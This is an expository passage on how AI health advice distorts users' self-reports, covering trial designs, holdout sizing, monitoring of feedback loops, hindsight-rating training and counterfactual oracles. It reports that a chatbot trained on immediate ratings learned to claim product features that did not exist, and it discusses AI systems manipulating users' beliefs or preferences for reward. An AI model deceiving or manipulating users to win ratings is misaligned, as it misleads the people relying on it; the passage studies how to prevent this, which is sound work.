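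Wang and colleagues asked for proof only from people who said they had been vaccinated, so they could rule out false claims, but not forgotten vaccinations or vaccinations among the 15% of participants who dropped out. Vaccination is also unusually easy to document, unlike recovery from a headache.

Researchers should check the accuracy of self-reports before the advice as well as afterwards. Sanjeevi and colleagues compared what 136 young people with diabetes said they ate with levels of fruit and vegetable pigments in their blood. Six months into a diet programme, reports matched the blood tests more closely in the programme group than in the control group (standardised coefficients of 0.54 and 0.38). But the programme can't have caused this gap, because there was already one before it started (0.45 and 0.23).

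### Assessors who don't know who got advice

Blinding assessors prevents their hopes for a product from influencing how they score its users, but it does much less when users score themselves. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* describes an "assessor-blinded" trial that compared mental health chatbots with a waiting list. Its outcomes included people's confidence in their ability to help themselves and their intention to do so. Blinding the staff can't stop participants from knowing whether they used a chatbot or waited.

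Blinding the participants is better where possible. In *A pragmatic double blind remote pilot feasibility randomised controlled trial*, people with Sjögren disease, an immune disorder, downloaded an app that randomly gave them either its full version or an information-only version. Blinding can work this way if people don't know what the other version offers. It is harder with an AI assistant, because most people know what one can do and would notice if theirs gave no advice.

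Blind assessors are most useful when they have something to examine besides the patient's account. In the Portuguese study, the three doctors who judged what level of care people needed agreed with one another in 344 of 385 cases. But they worked from clinical notes, which partly record what patients said, so their agreement doesn't rule out an error that the symptom checker introduced.

A trial at an Australian pregnancy and parenting helpline shows the value and the limits of blinding. *A stepped wedge cluster randomised trial of nurse-delivered Teach-Back* (Morony, Weir and colleagues, 2018) tested training nurses to ask callers to repeat the advice in their own words. All the nurses eventually took the training, in random order. The people who interviewed callers afterwards did not know which nurses had been trained, and callers were not explicitly told about the trial.

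After the training, the nurses had 2.3 times the odds of giving their own communication the top rating. The training had no detectable effect on the main outcome, whether callers felt they had enough information. If Morony and colleagues had relied on the nurses' ratings, they would have reported a clear success.

However, blinding could not control who answered the survey. Of the callers researchers tried to survey, 59% completed the interview if their nurse had not yet been trained, compared with 49% if the nurse had been. Part of that gap may have arisen because the figures include wrong numbers and repeat callers, and repeat callers probably became more common later in the trial, when more nurses had been trained.

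### Outcomes that advice should not affect

Researchers can also ask about something the advice could not have changed. Suppose people rate how badly a rash itches on the first day, before any of them get advice, and a week later the researchers ask them to recall that rating. If people who got advice recall a worse itch than people who didn't, they will overstate their improvement, and the researchers have found a reporting effect without examining anyone.

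Researchers can detect selection effects by comparing facts they know about every participant, such as age or the number of doctor's visits in the previous year. Randomly assigned groups should be similar on these facts. If the people who answer the final survey differ on them between groups, the advice has probably affected who answered.

These tests can reveal distortion but can't correct for it, because its size may differ between questions. Advice might distort people's memory of itching by one point and their judgment of recovery by three, or the reverse. Finding no distortion is also weak evidence unless the same bias would plausibly affect both questions. For example, someone who wants to please the developer may exaggerate how much the advice helped, but has no reason to lie about their age.

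A trial of phone notifications for people with high blood pressure could have supported such a test. In *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues (2026) sent some messages about walking and others about salt. A message about salt should have little effect on how far someone walks in the next hour, so a jump in steps after one would suggest a problem with the data. But Golbus and colleagues examined each type of message's effect only on the outcome it was meant to change.

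### Randomising every occasion

The notification study was a micro-randomised trial, which randomises each occasion for advice instead of assigning each person to one group for the whole study. Four times a day, each participant had a 25% chance of being sent a message. Over six months, 287 people provided 187,517 such occasions. Each person serves as their own comparison, so researchers can detect small effects with few participants.

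People took about 1% more steps in the hour after a message about walking than they did without a message (interval 2% fewer to 4% more). App use almost doubled within an hour of a message about salt, but people did not log more low-salt food choices over the next day, so a developer that treated app use as a sign of better eating would have been wrong.

A study of AI feedback for trainee therapists shows that randomising many times doesn't make self-reports more accurate. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026), 25 students practised with simulated patients. After each session, the system randomly chose one of four ways for the student to review it. Students rated their learning highest, at 5.9 out of 7, when they compared specific things they had said with an AI's suggestions. They rated it 4.6 when they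 reviewed the whole session without AI feedback.

In the session after the highest-rated review, students used strong questions less, one of four skills that the researchers measured automatically. Louie and colleagues suggest that the students may have been trying other techniques. The drop could also be chance, because the researchers made twelve comparisons, testing three kinds of review against the baseline on each of the four skills. The ratings are also limited because the students chose which reviews to rate, and they rated only 91 of the 171 that the system had chosen at random.

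Micro-randomised trials suit effects that appear quickly and then fade. If Monday's advice still influences someone on Friday, withholding advice on Friday does not give a clean comparison. Slow changes are also hard to trace to a particular kind of advice, because everyone receives a mixture. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a study that randomised exercise messages daily. The researchers could match surveys from before and after the study for only 28 people, and no single question showed a statistically reliable change.

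*The CAST-framework* (2026) lists four things researchers need to specify when planning such a trial: the short-term outcome, the smallest effect worth detecting, the expected number of usable occasions per person, and the probability of giving the advice on each occasion. The design is unsuitable for the chest pain case because most people don't have new chest pain every week, so each person would provide too few usable occasions.

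The outcome also has to be independent of the feedback the system learns from. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) compares five ways of producing health messages, some of which learn from users' helpfulness ratings. Judging all five by those ratings would give an unfair advantage to the methods that learned from them.

### Combining the designs in one study

A new rash is a better subject for a trial than a possible heart attack, for which withholding advice would be unethical. Most rashes are harmless, and a photograph can show whether one has gone. Everyone would first answer the same safety questions, and the researchers would send anyone with warning signs to a doctor. The app would then randomly give each remaining person either the assistant's advice or a general page about skin care.

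A week later, the app asks everyone whether the rash has cleared up. The researchers also request a photograph from a random half of each group, chosen at the start, whether or not those people answer the survey. Doctors judge the photographs without knowing which group each person was in.

The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

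Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates to compare. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| Difference to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| Reported recovery of 50% against 60% | 385 |
| Specificity of 0.90 against 0.75 | 97 who have not recovered |
| Sensitivity of 0.90 against 0.95 | 432 who have recovered |

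If half of the rashes clear up, the researchers need about 194 photographs per group to find 97 people who have not recovered. Those 194 photographs are half of the 385 they are already recruiting. If 90% clear up, they need 970. A study of this size could not detect the small rise in sensitivity, but that matters less in the example because the fall in specificity produces 7.5 of the 10 false points.

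With 194 photographs per group, the study would measure the true difference in recovery only to within about 10 percentage points either way. It could therefore show that advice distorts reports without ruling out that the advice also helps. Photographs from all 385 people in each group would narrow the margin to about 7 points, so the researchers should ask everyone for one if collecting them costs little.

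These numbers assume that everyone responds. If 80% do, the researchers need 482 people per group and must request about 243 photographs from each group. Some people may also refuse to join a study in which they might not get the assistant, as METR found with programmers. *Robust Designs for Prospective Randomized Trials Surveying Sensitive Topics* (2021) proposes making a trial large enough for the worst case, in which the people who misreport are those whose outcomes would distort the result most.

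The researchers could add a Solomon comparison by asking a random half of each group about their plans at the start, to test whether those questions change the effect of advice. With 385 people per group, they could detect only a change of about 20 points or more. To detect a change of 10 points, they would need about four times as many people.

Suppose the survey shows recovery of 50% without advice and 60% with it. Any one of the three effects could produce that result:

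| Explanation | True recovery without and with advice | Accuracy of reports | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| State effect | 50% and 60% | Perfect in both groups | Everyone |
| Reporting effect | 50% and 50% | Specificity falls from 0.90 to 0.75, and sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 0.95 | Everyone |
| Selection effect | 50% and 50% | Perfect in both groups | Without advice, 75% of everyone; with advice, 90% of people who recovered and 60% of the rest |

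In the last row, 75% of each group answers the survey. Equal response rates therefore don't rule out a selection effect, although researchers in many trials cite them as reassurance. The photographs can distinguish the three explanations only if they also come from people who ignored the survey. If the researchers requested photographs only from people who had answered, a pure selection effect would look like a real recovery.

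This study would test only one version of the assistant. To find out whether the distortion grows after retraining, researchers would have to repeat the study or keep a permanent holdout group.

The table compares what each design can show about the three effects.

| Design | State effect | Reporting effect | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before and after advice | Can't separate it from natural recovery | Can't separate it from real change, unless the fact is fixed | Shows who drops out, but not why |
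| Plans recorded before advice | Needs a control group | Keeps advice from influencing the stated plan | Shows whether people with certain plans drop out |
| Randomised advice, self-reported outcome | Mixed with the reporting effect | Mixed with the state effect | Unequal response rates reveal it, but equal ones don't rule it out |
| Solomon four-group design | Shows whether prior questions alter the measured effect | Can't separate it from real change without a reference outcome | Not addressed |
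| Randomised advice and question timing | Excluded, if the question is about the past | Detected | Can imitate a reporting effect if people leave early |
| Random subsample checked in both groups | Measured | Measured | Measured, if the sample includes people who did not answer |
| Assessors blind to advice | Measured, if they examine more than the patient's account | Removes the assessors' bias, but not the patients' | Not addressed |
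| Outcomes that advice should not affect | Not measured | Gives a warning | Gives a warning |
| Micro-randomised trial | Measured, if it is short-lived and the outcome is not a self-report | Mixed with the state effect if the outcome is a self-report | Shows whether advice changes how often people respond |

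## How can a running service keep its feedback usable?

A trial measures how one version of a system distorted people's reports over a few weeks or months. A service that keeps retraining also needs ways to keep feedback usable between trials. The easiest involve changing what the service asks its users, when it asks, and what it stores with each answer.

### Collecting reports that a developer can check

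The Portuguese symptom checker asked users about their plans before it showed them any advice. An app can also ask about symptoms before giving advice, and store any later change as a new entry instead of overwriting the first answer. This is harder for an AI assistant, because only the user's opening message comes before its first reply. The developer can mark that message as the one description the conversation had not yet influenced, although the user may already have asked another chatbot. Extra questions will also make some users quit before the end.

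Each self-report needs a record of the advice that came before it, including the exact text, the model version, the time, and whether the user opened the advice. If developers discover that one version played down chest pain, they can find the ratings that followed that version's answers and leave them out of training.

The same goes for labels that come from software. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) recommend recording the source of every training label, including labels from AI judges, which are models that grade another system's output. They treat any update to a judge's underlying model as a new judge, even if the product name stays the same. In one audit they cite, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%, so a "confirmed error" label means little without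 the instructions that produced it.

The most direct remedy for verification bias is to follow up a random sample of users, whatever advice they received. In the earlier example, 4% of the users whom the app told to stay home were seriously ill. The developer could estimate that share to within 2 percentage points by following up about 370 of the users told to stay home. If it instead followed up 300 and found no serious illness, it could be 95% confident that the true share was below 1%. Most of the money would go on examining people who feel fine, and the developer would have to work hard to reach those who don't reply.

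An AI judge that reads the conversations in place of self-reports can miss unsafe answers. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an evaluation of a children's medical system in which judges asked for a simple pass or fail passed 89% to 100% of the answers that doctors had rated unsafe. They want clinicians to review a random sample of the cases a judge did not flag, without seeing its verdict. They cite a study of mammograms in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy.

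A service can also ask for a second rating once the user knows how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with 200 people who used a chatbot to shop for a product with a required feature, such as a screen with 8K resolution. Participants rated the chatbot right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

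| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate (buyers could return the product) | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. However, a shopper can learn for certain whether a screen is 8K, while someone whose chest discomfort fades still doesn't know what caused it. People who decided not to buy learned nothing new before their second rating, so those the chatbot had wrongly put off a good product never found out. In a real service, fewer people would answer the second question than the first, so the second ratings might not represent all users.

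### How large should a holdout be?

Even excellent records describe only people who received the advice. To learn what happens without it, a service can withhold the advice from a randomly chosen group, called a holdout. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes retraining medical risk scores only on such a group. Patients who received a score but no treatment are not a substitute, because doctors chose whom to leave untreated.

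A larger holdout gives the next version more data but leaves more people without the current one. If N people need the service and n of them are in the holdout, then

total cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost to a person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost to a person whose score comes from a model trained on n people. As n grows, k₂ falls quickly at first and then slowly. The best holdout size is reached when adding one more person to the holdout raises that person's expected cost by as much as the better model lowers the total cost to everyone else.

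Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Doctors use a score to choose the 10% of women who should take aspirin, and researchers refit the score every five years, a period with about 400,000 pregnancies. The best holdout is 10,271 women by one method and 13,313 by another, or about 3% of the pregnancies. The expected numbers of cases are 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size hardly matters in this range. The researchers did not have the original patients' data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how the score improves with more training.

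Women in the holdout face a higher risk of pre-eclampsia, while the benefit goes to women who become pregnant in the next five years. The paper gives the risk without the score as 2.35% in one place and 2.2% in another, and its totals imply a risk of about 2.04% with the score. At those rates, a holdout of 10,271 women would have between 16 and 32 extra cases. Using the score across the whole population prevents between about 600 and 1,200 cases.

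The choice is harder for small services, which may have to hold out a larger share of their users. If a model's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of people it is trained on, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the number of users, so a service with 100 times as many users needs a holdout only ten times as large. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise making the holdout slightly too large rather than too small, because a model trained on too few people can do much more damage.

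A holdout also stops working if the advice leaks into it. Doctors may learn what the score tends to recommend and apply this to patients without scores. One solution is to assign whole groups of doctors to work with or without the score. A consumer app has less control, since a user who gets no answer can ask another chatbot.

### When is it wrong to withhold advice?

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to use a holdout can be the less ethical choice, because everyone then depends on a less accurate score. They accept that this argument fails where it would be unacceptable for even one person to go without the score. In that case, k₁ in their formula would be infinite, and the service would have to use a worse model. They think holdouts are easier to justify for problems such as tooth decay, where the harm is limited and ordinary care is often good enough.

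Their argument is about total harm, so it doesn't settle whether a service may impose that harm on particular people without asking them. It also assumes that people in the holdout still receive ordinary care. In the pre-eclampsia example, a doctor examines every woman and can prescribe aspirin without the score. A health app may not involve a doctor at all, and Gallup found that some users turn to AI because they can't pay for one.

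For the person with chest discomfort, an app should never withhold a warning to seek emergency care. A holdout is easier to defend if the app first screens everyone for danger signs, limits the holdout to minor complaints, and tells users in advance that it sometimes withholds advice. Several other designs use randomization without permanently denying anyone advice, but each provides less information than a holdout.

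| Design | What chance decides | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed advice | Who sees the advice at once and who sees it a day later | Any comparison after the delay ends |
| Varied wording | Whether the same recommendation comes with, for example, a suggested diagnosis | Any comparison with no advice |
| Staggered launch | Which regions or clinics get a new version first | The comparison, once everyone has the new version |
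| Random invitations | Who gets a reminder or a link to the service | Information about people whom the invitation doesn't sway |

The Sichuan hospital trial used the last of these designs, and the low take-up there shows why it needs many participants.

Varied wording also requires large numbers if its effect is small. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, study how many people a developer needs to find out whether predictions change outcomes. If α₀ and α₁ are the shares of two groups who have the outcome, their formula for the number in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is

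N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] ÷ [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

By this calculation, detecting a difference between 20% and 25% takes 536 people per group, and detecting one between 20% and 21% takes about 12,500. At these sizes, the expected difference only just reaches statistical significance, so the test would miss a real difference that large about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about twice as many people.

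Gower-Winter and Krempl assign the predictions themselves at random. In a health app, that would mean telling randomly chosen people that they are probably fine. The app can avoid this by varying only the wording of a sound recommendation.

### Monitoring a model that changes treatment

Between updates, a developer wants to be alerted if the model gets worse. Ordinary monitoring compares predictions with outcomes, but successful treatment can make a correct warning look like a false alarm, as in the sepsis example. The same could happen to a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within a month, if doctors give flagged patients early follow-up appointments.

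*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares six ways of monitoring such a model, each pairing one of three standards with one of two sources of data. The standards require predictions to be accurate on average, accurate within chosen groups of patients, or not overconfident for any group. The data come either from doctors' ordinary decisions or from patients whose treatment the hospital has partly randomised.

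For the first two standards, the method gives extra weight to patients whose treatment was unusual. If one high-risk patient in ten goes without an appointment, each of those patients counts ten times. The method fails if doctors trust the model so much that they give every high-risk patient an appointment, because the data then include no high-risk patients who went without one. Feng and colleagues point out that this becomes more likely as the model becomes more accurate.

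In their simulations, the model's accuracy dropped suddenly after 500 patients. Monitoring that ignored the effect of treatment raised the alarm first in some situations and among the last in others. Of the methods that accounted for treatment, checking for overconfidence was consistently the best at detecting the drop. Randomising treatment sped up detection when the model had become worse for patients with follow-up appointments, but slowed it when the model had become worse for patients without them, because randomisation left fewer of those patients to observe.

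Feng and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable, in this case, to check for overconfidence using doctors' ordinary decisions. The hospital then doesn't have to randomise anyone, but it has to assume, without being able to verify it from the records, that they contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. An alarm may also mean that the model was overconfident about some small group from the start.

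The earlier paper *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) examines a simpler method that monitors only untreated patients. This can work if doctors' treatment choices depend only on recorded information, or if any bias in those choices stays constant. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone whose predicted risk was above 50%, and the model had come to perform worst for those patients. The alarm came much later because so few of them were left untreated to reveal the problem.

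The same paper recommends monitoring and retraining on separate data, since using the same outcomes for both can bias the check, though this leaves less data for each task. Feng and colleagues also tested their method on real records, using a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when the model was left unchanged, while a continually retrained version stayed accurate.

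Both methods suit hospitals better than consumer apps. A hospital records who got an appointment and often why, but an app usually doesn't know whether a user followed its advice, let alone why. In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) go beyond raising alarms by repeatedly adjusting a model to keep its errors within a set limit, even as its predictions change outcomes. They tested this on loan defaults, where the lender eventually learns whether a borrower has repaid.

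A developer also has to decide in advance what to do when an alarm goes off. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend setting rules for restoring the previous version if clinical performance falls short, even if an AI judge's scores have risen. They also recommend testing each new version on cases that weren't used to build it. Those cases lose their value once developers use the results to make revisions, so developers have to keep collecting new ones or strictly limit how often anyone sees the results.

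### Training on ratings given with hindsight

The second chatbot in the shopping study did better because Liang and colleagues had changed when the evaluator gave its feedback during training. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model plays a customer who talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. The simulated customer judges the conversation only after the simulation reveals whether the product meets the customer's needs.

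The researchers scored the true benefit of each customer's decision: −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable option. Training on immediate ratings taught the chatbot to claim features that products didn't have, and simulated customers' satisfaction rose while their benefit fell below zero. Training on hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and benefit. Human participants' average benefit was −0.16 with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 0.43 with the one trained on hindsight ratings.

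Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate to remove the incentive to mislead. If the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. I agree about the incentive, but an inaccurate simulation can still train the chatbot to give bad advice. If it wrongly treats all chest discomfort as indigestion, the simulated customers will recover at home and praise the advice to rest.

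The shopping simulation could easily determine outcomes because the researchers had written a table of every product's features, but no such table exists for a stranger's symptoms. In hindsight, people also see only the results of what they did, so a user who rested and recovered still can't compare that with going to hospital. In the earlier experiment with simulated users, those who tried something harmful had a pleasant first experience, so feedback based on short-term hindsight would have rewarded the harmful advice too.

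The benefit also carried over to other tasks. The researchers trained one model only on shopping conversations, but its hindsight version still did better than both the original and the version trained on immediate ratings in tests of false statements, sycophancy and privacy. Some gains were small. On a measure of sycophancy where lower is better, the hindsight version scored 0.667, the original 0.685 and the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700.

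### Scoring only the answers that nobody read

A more radical idea is to learn only from occasions when the system could not have influenced anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed this for a hypothetical AI that answers questions and is clever enough to manipulate its readers. In their design, called the counterfactual oracle, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores the hidden answer against what happened. Answers that people read earn no score.

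If the score is the negative of the squared error, the oracle does best by predicting the average outcome in a world where nobody sees its prediction. It gains nothing from making a self-fulfilling prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a simulation of company profits. When people read a forecast, the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would earn 6 without a forecast earns 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The oracle learns to forecast 6, which is exactly right when nobody reads it and 1.8 too low when people do. A system retrained on forecasts that people had read would instead settle at 10.5, because a forecast of 10.5 produces a profit of 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

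The design thus gives up accuracy about what happens when people use it. That is an advantage for warnings, since a good warning should prevent the outcome it predicts. Learning is also slow. If the system hides a random 1% of answers, it needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores, and each hidden answer leaves someone without help, just as a holdout does.

Armstrong and O'Rourke add that asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. So an app could use hidden answers to learn to estimate a user's risk of a heart attack, but it couldn't use them to learn whether its advice to rest works, because users can't follow advice they haven't read. They also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first answer is hidden, as an app's users might do with another chatbot.

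*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are hidden only inside the model the system uses for planning. Real users would still get answers, but the result would depend on how well that model predicts what people do without them.

### Giving no credit for influencing the user

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) leaves the answer visible and changes how training scores it. The paper calls things like a person's preferences or political beliefs "delicate" because it is hard to say what they should be and easy to manipulate them for the worse. The training objective gives the system credit for its results, except those it achieves by changing something delicate.

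The developer calculates how the user's preferences would have developed under some default behaviour, then scores each action by those preferences. A news service would still earn credit for showing people articles they already like, but none for making their tastes more predictable. The simplest version freezes a model of the user's preferences at the start and scores every action by it.

Farquhar and colleagues tried three versions in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. All three slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. The simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat. Removing the reward for influence makes a system safe only if its unintended influence is harmless, which is hard to prove.

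The method also requires a causal model of how people change. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effects it needs, so developers must add assumptions or rely on simulations. They also have to choose the default behaviour, and a poor choice makes the scores wrong.

Advice poses a further difficulty because it works largely by changing what people believe. If an app's objective treated users' beliefs about their chest pain as delicate, the app would get no credit for convincing them to go to hospital. A developer might do better to treat only users' opinions of the app as delicate. The app would then get credit when a heart attack was treated, but not for making users rate it more generously. Farquhar and colleagues didn't test anything like this, and the developer would still need a record of who had a heart attack.

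### What the rules require after launch

According to Frik and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect, document and analyse relevant data throughout a system's life. An amendment has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also includes monitoring after launch in its guidance on AI risk.

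Frik and colleagues found no official standards for how a feedback tool should work. They focused mainly on whether users can find and understand such tools, but the lack of standards matters for distortion too. A company could systematically collect millions of ratings without recording which advice came before each one or following up with users who didn't rate.

Rules on updates can also affect whether anyone notices the problem. In the 2023 revision of their paper, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues wrote that the EU required a new approval for each update of a risk model, while the American approach let developers update as necessary. They warned that biases from retraining could go undetected under the American approach.

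Many medical products have no published plan for finding such biases. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a study in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after launch. It also notes that monitoring is difficult in practice because there are few confirmed outcomes to check predictions against.

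*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers watch for changes in the model while the organisations that use it check safety and patterns of use. It describes monitoring people's health outcomes as an eventual goal, but notes that different organisations hold the data and may be unable to share them. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest that hospitals ask vendors where their training labels came from, which hospitals can do without waiting for new rules.
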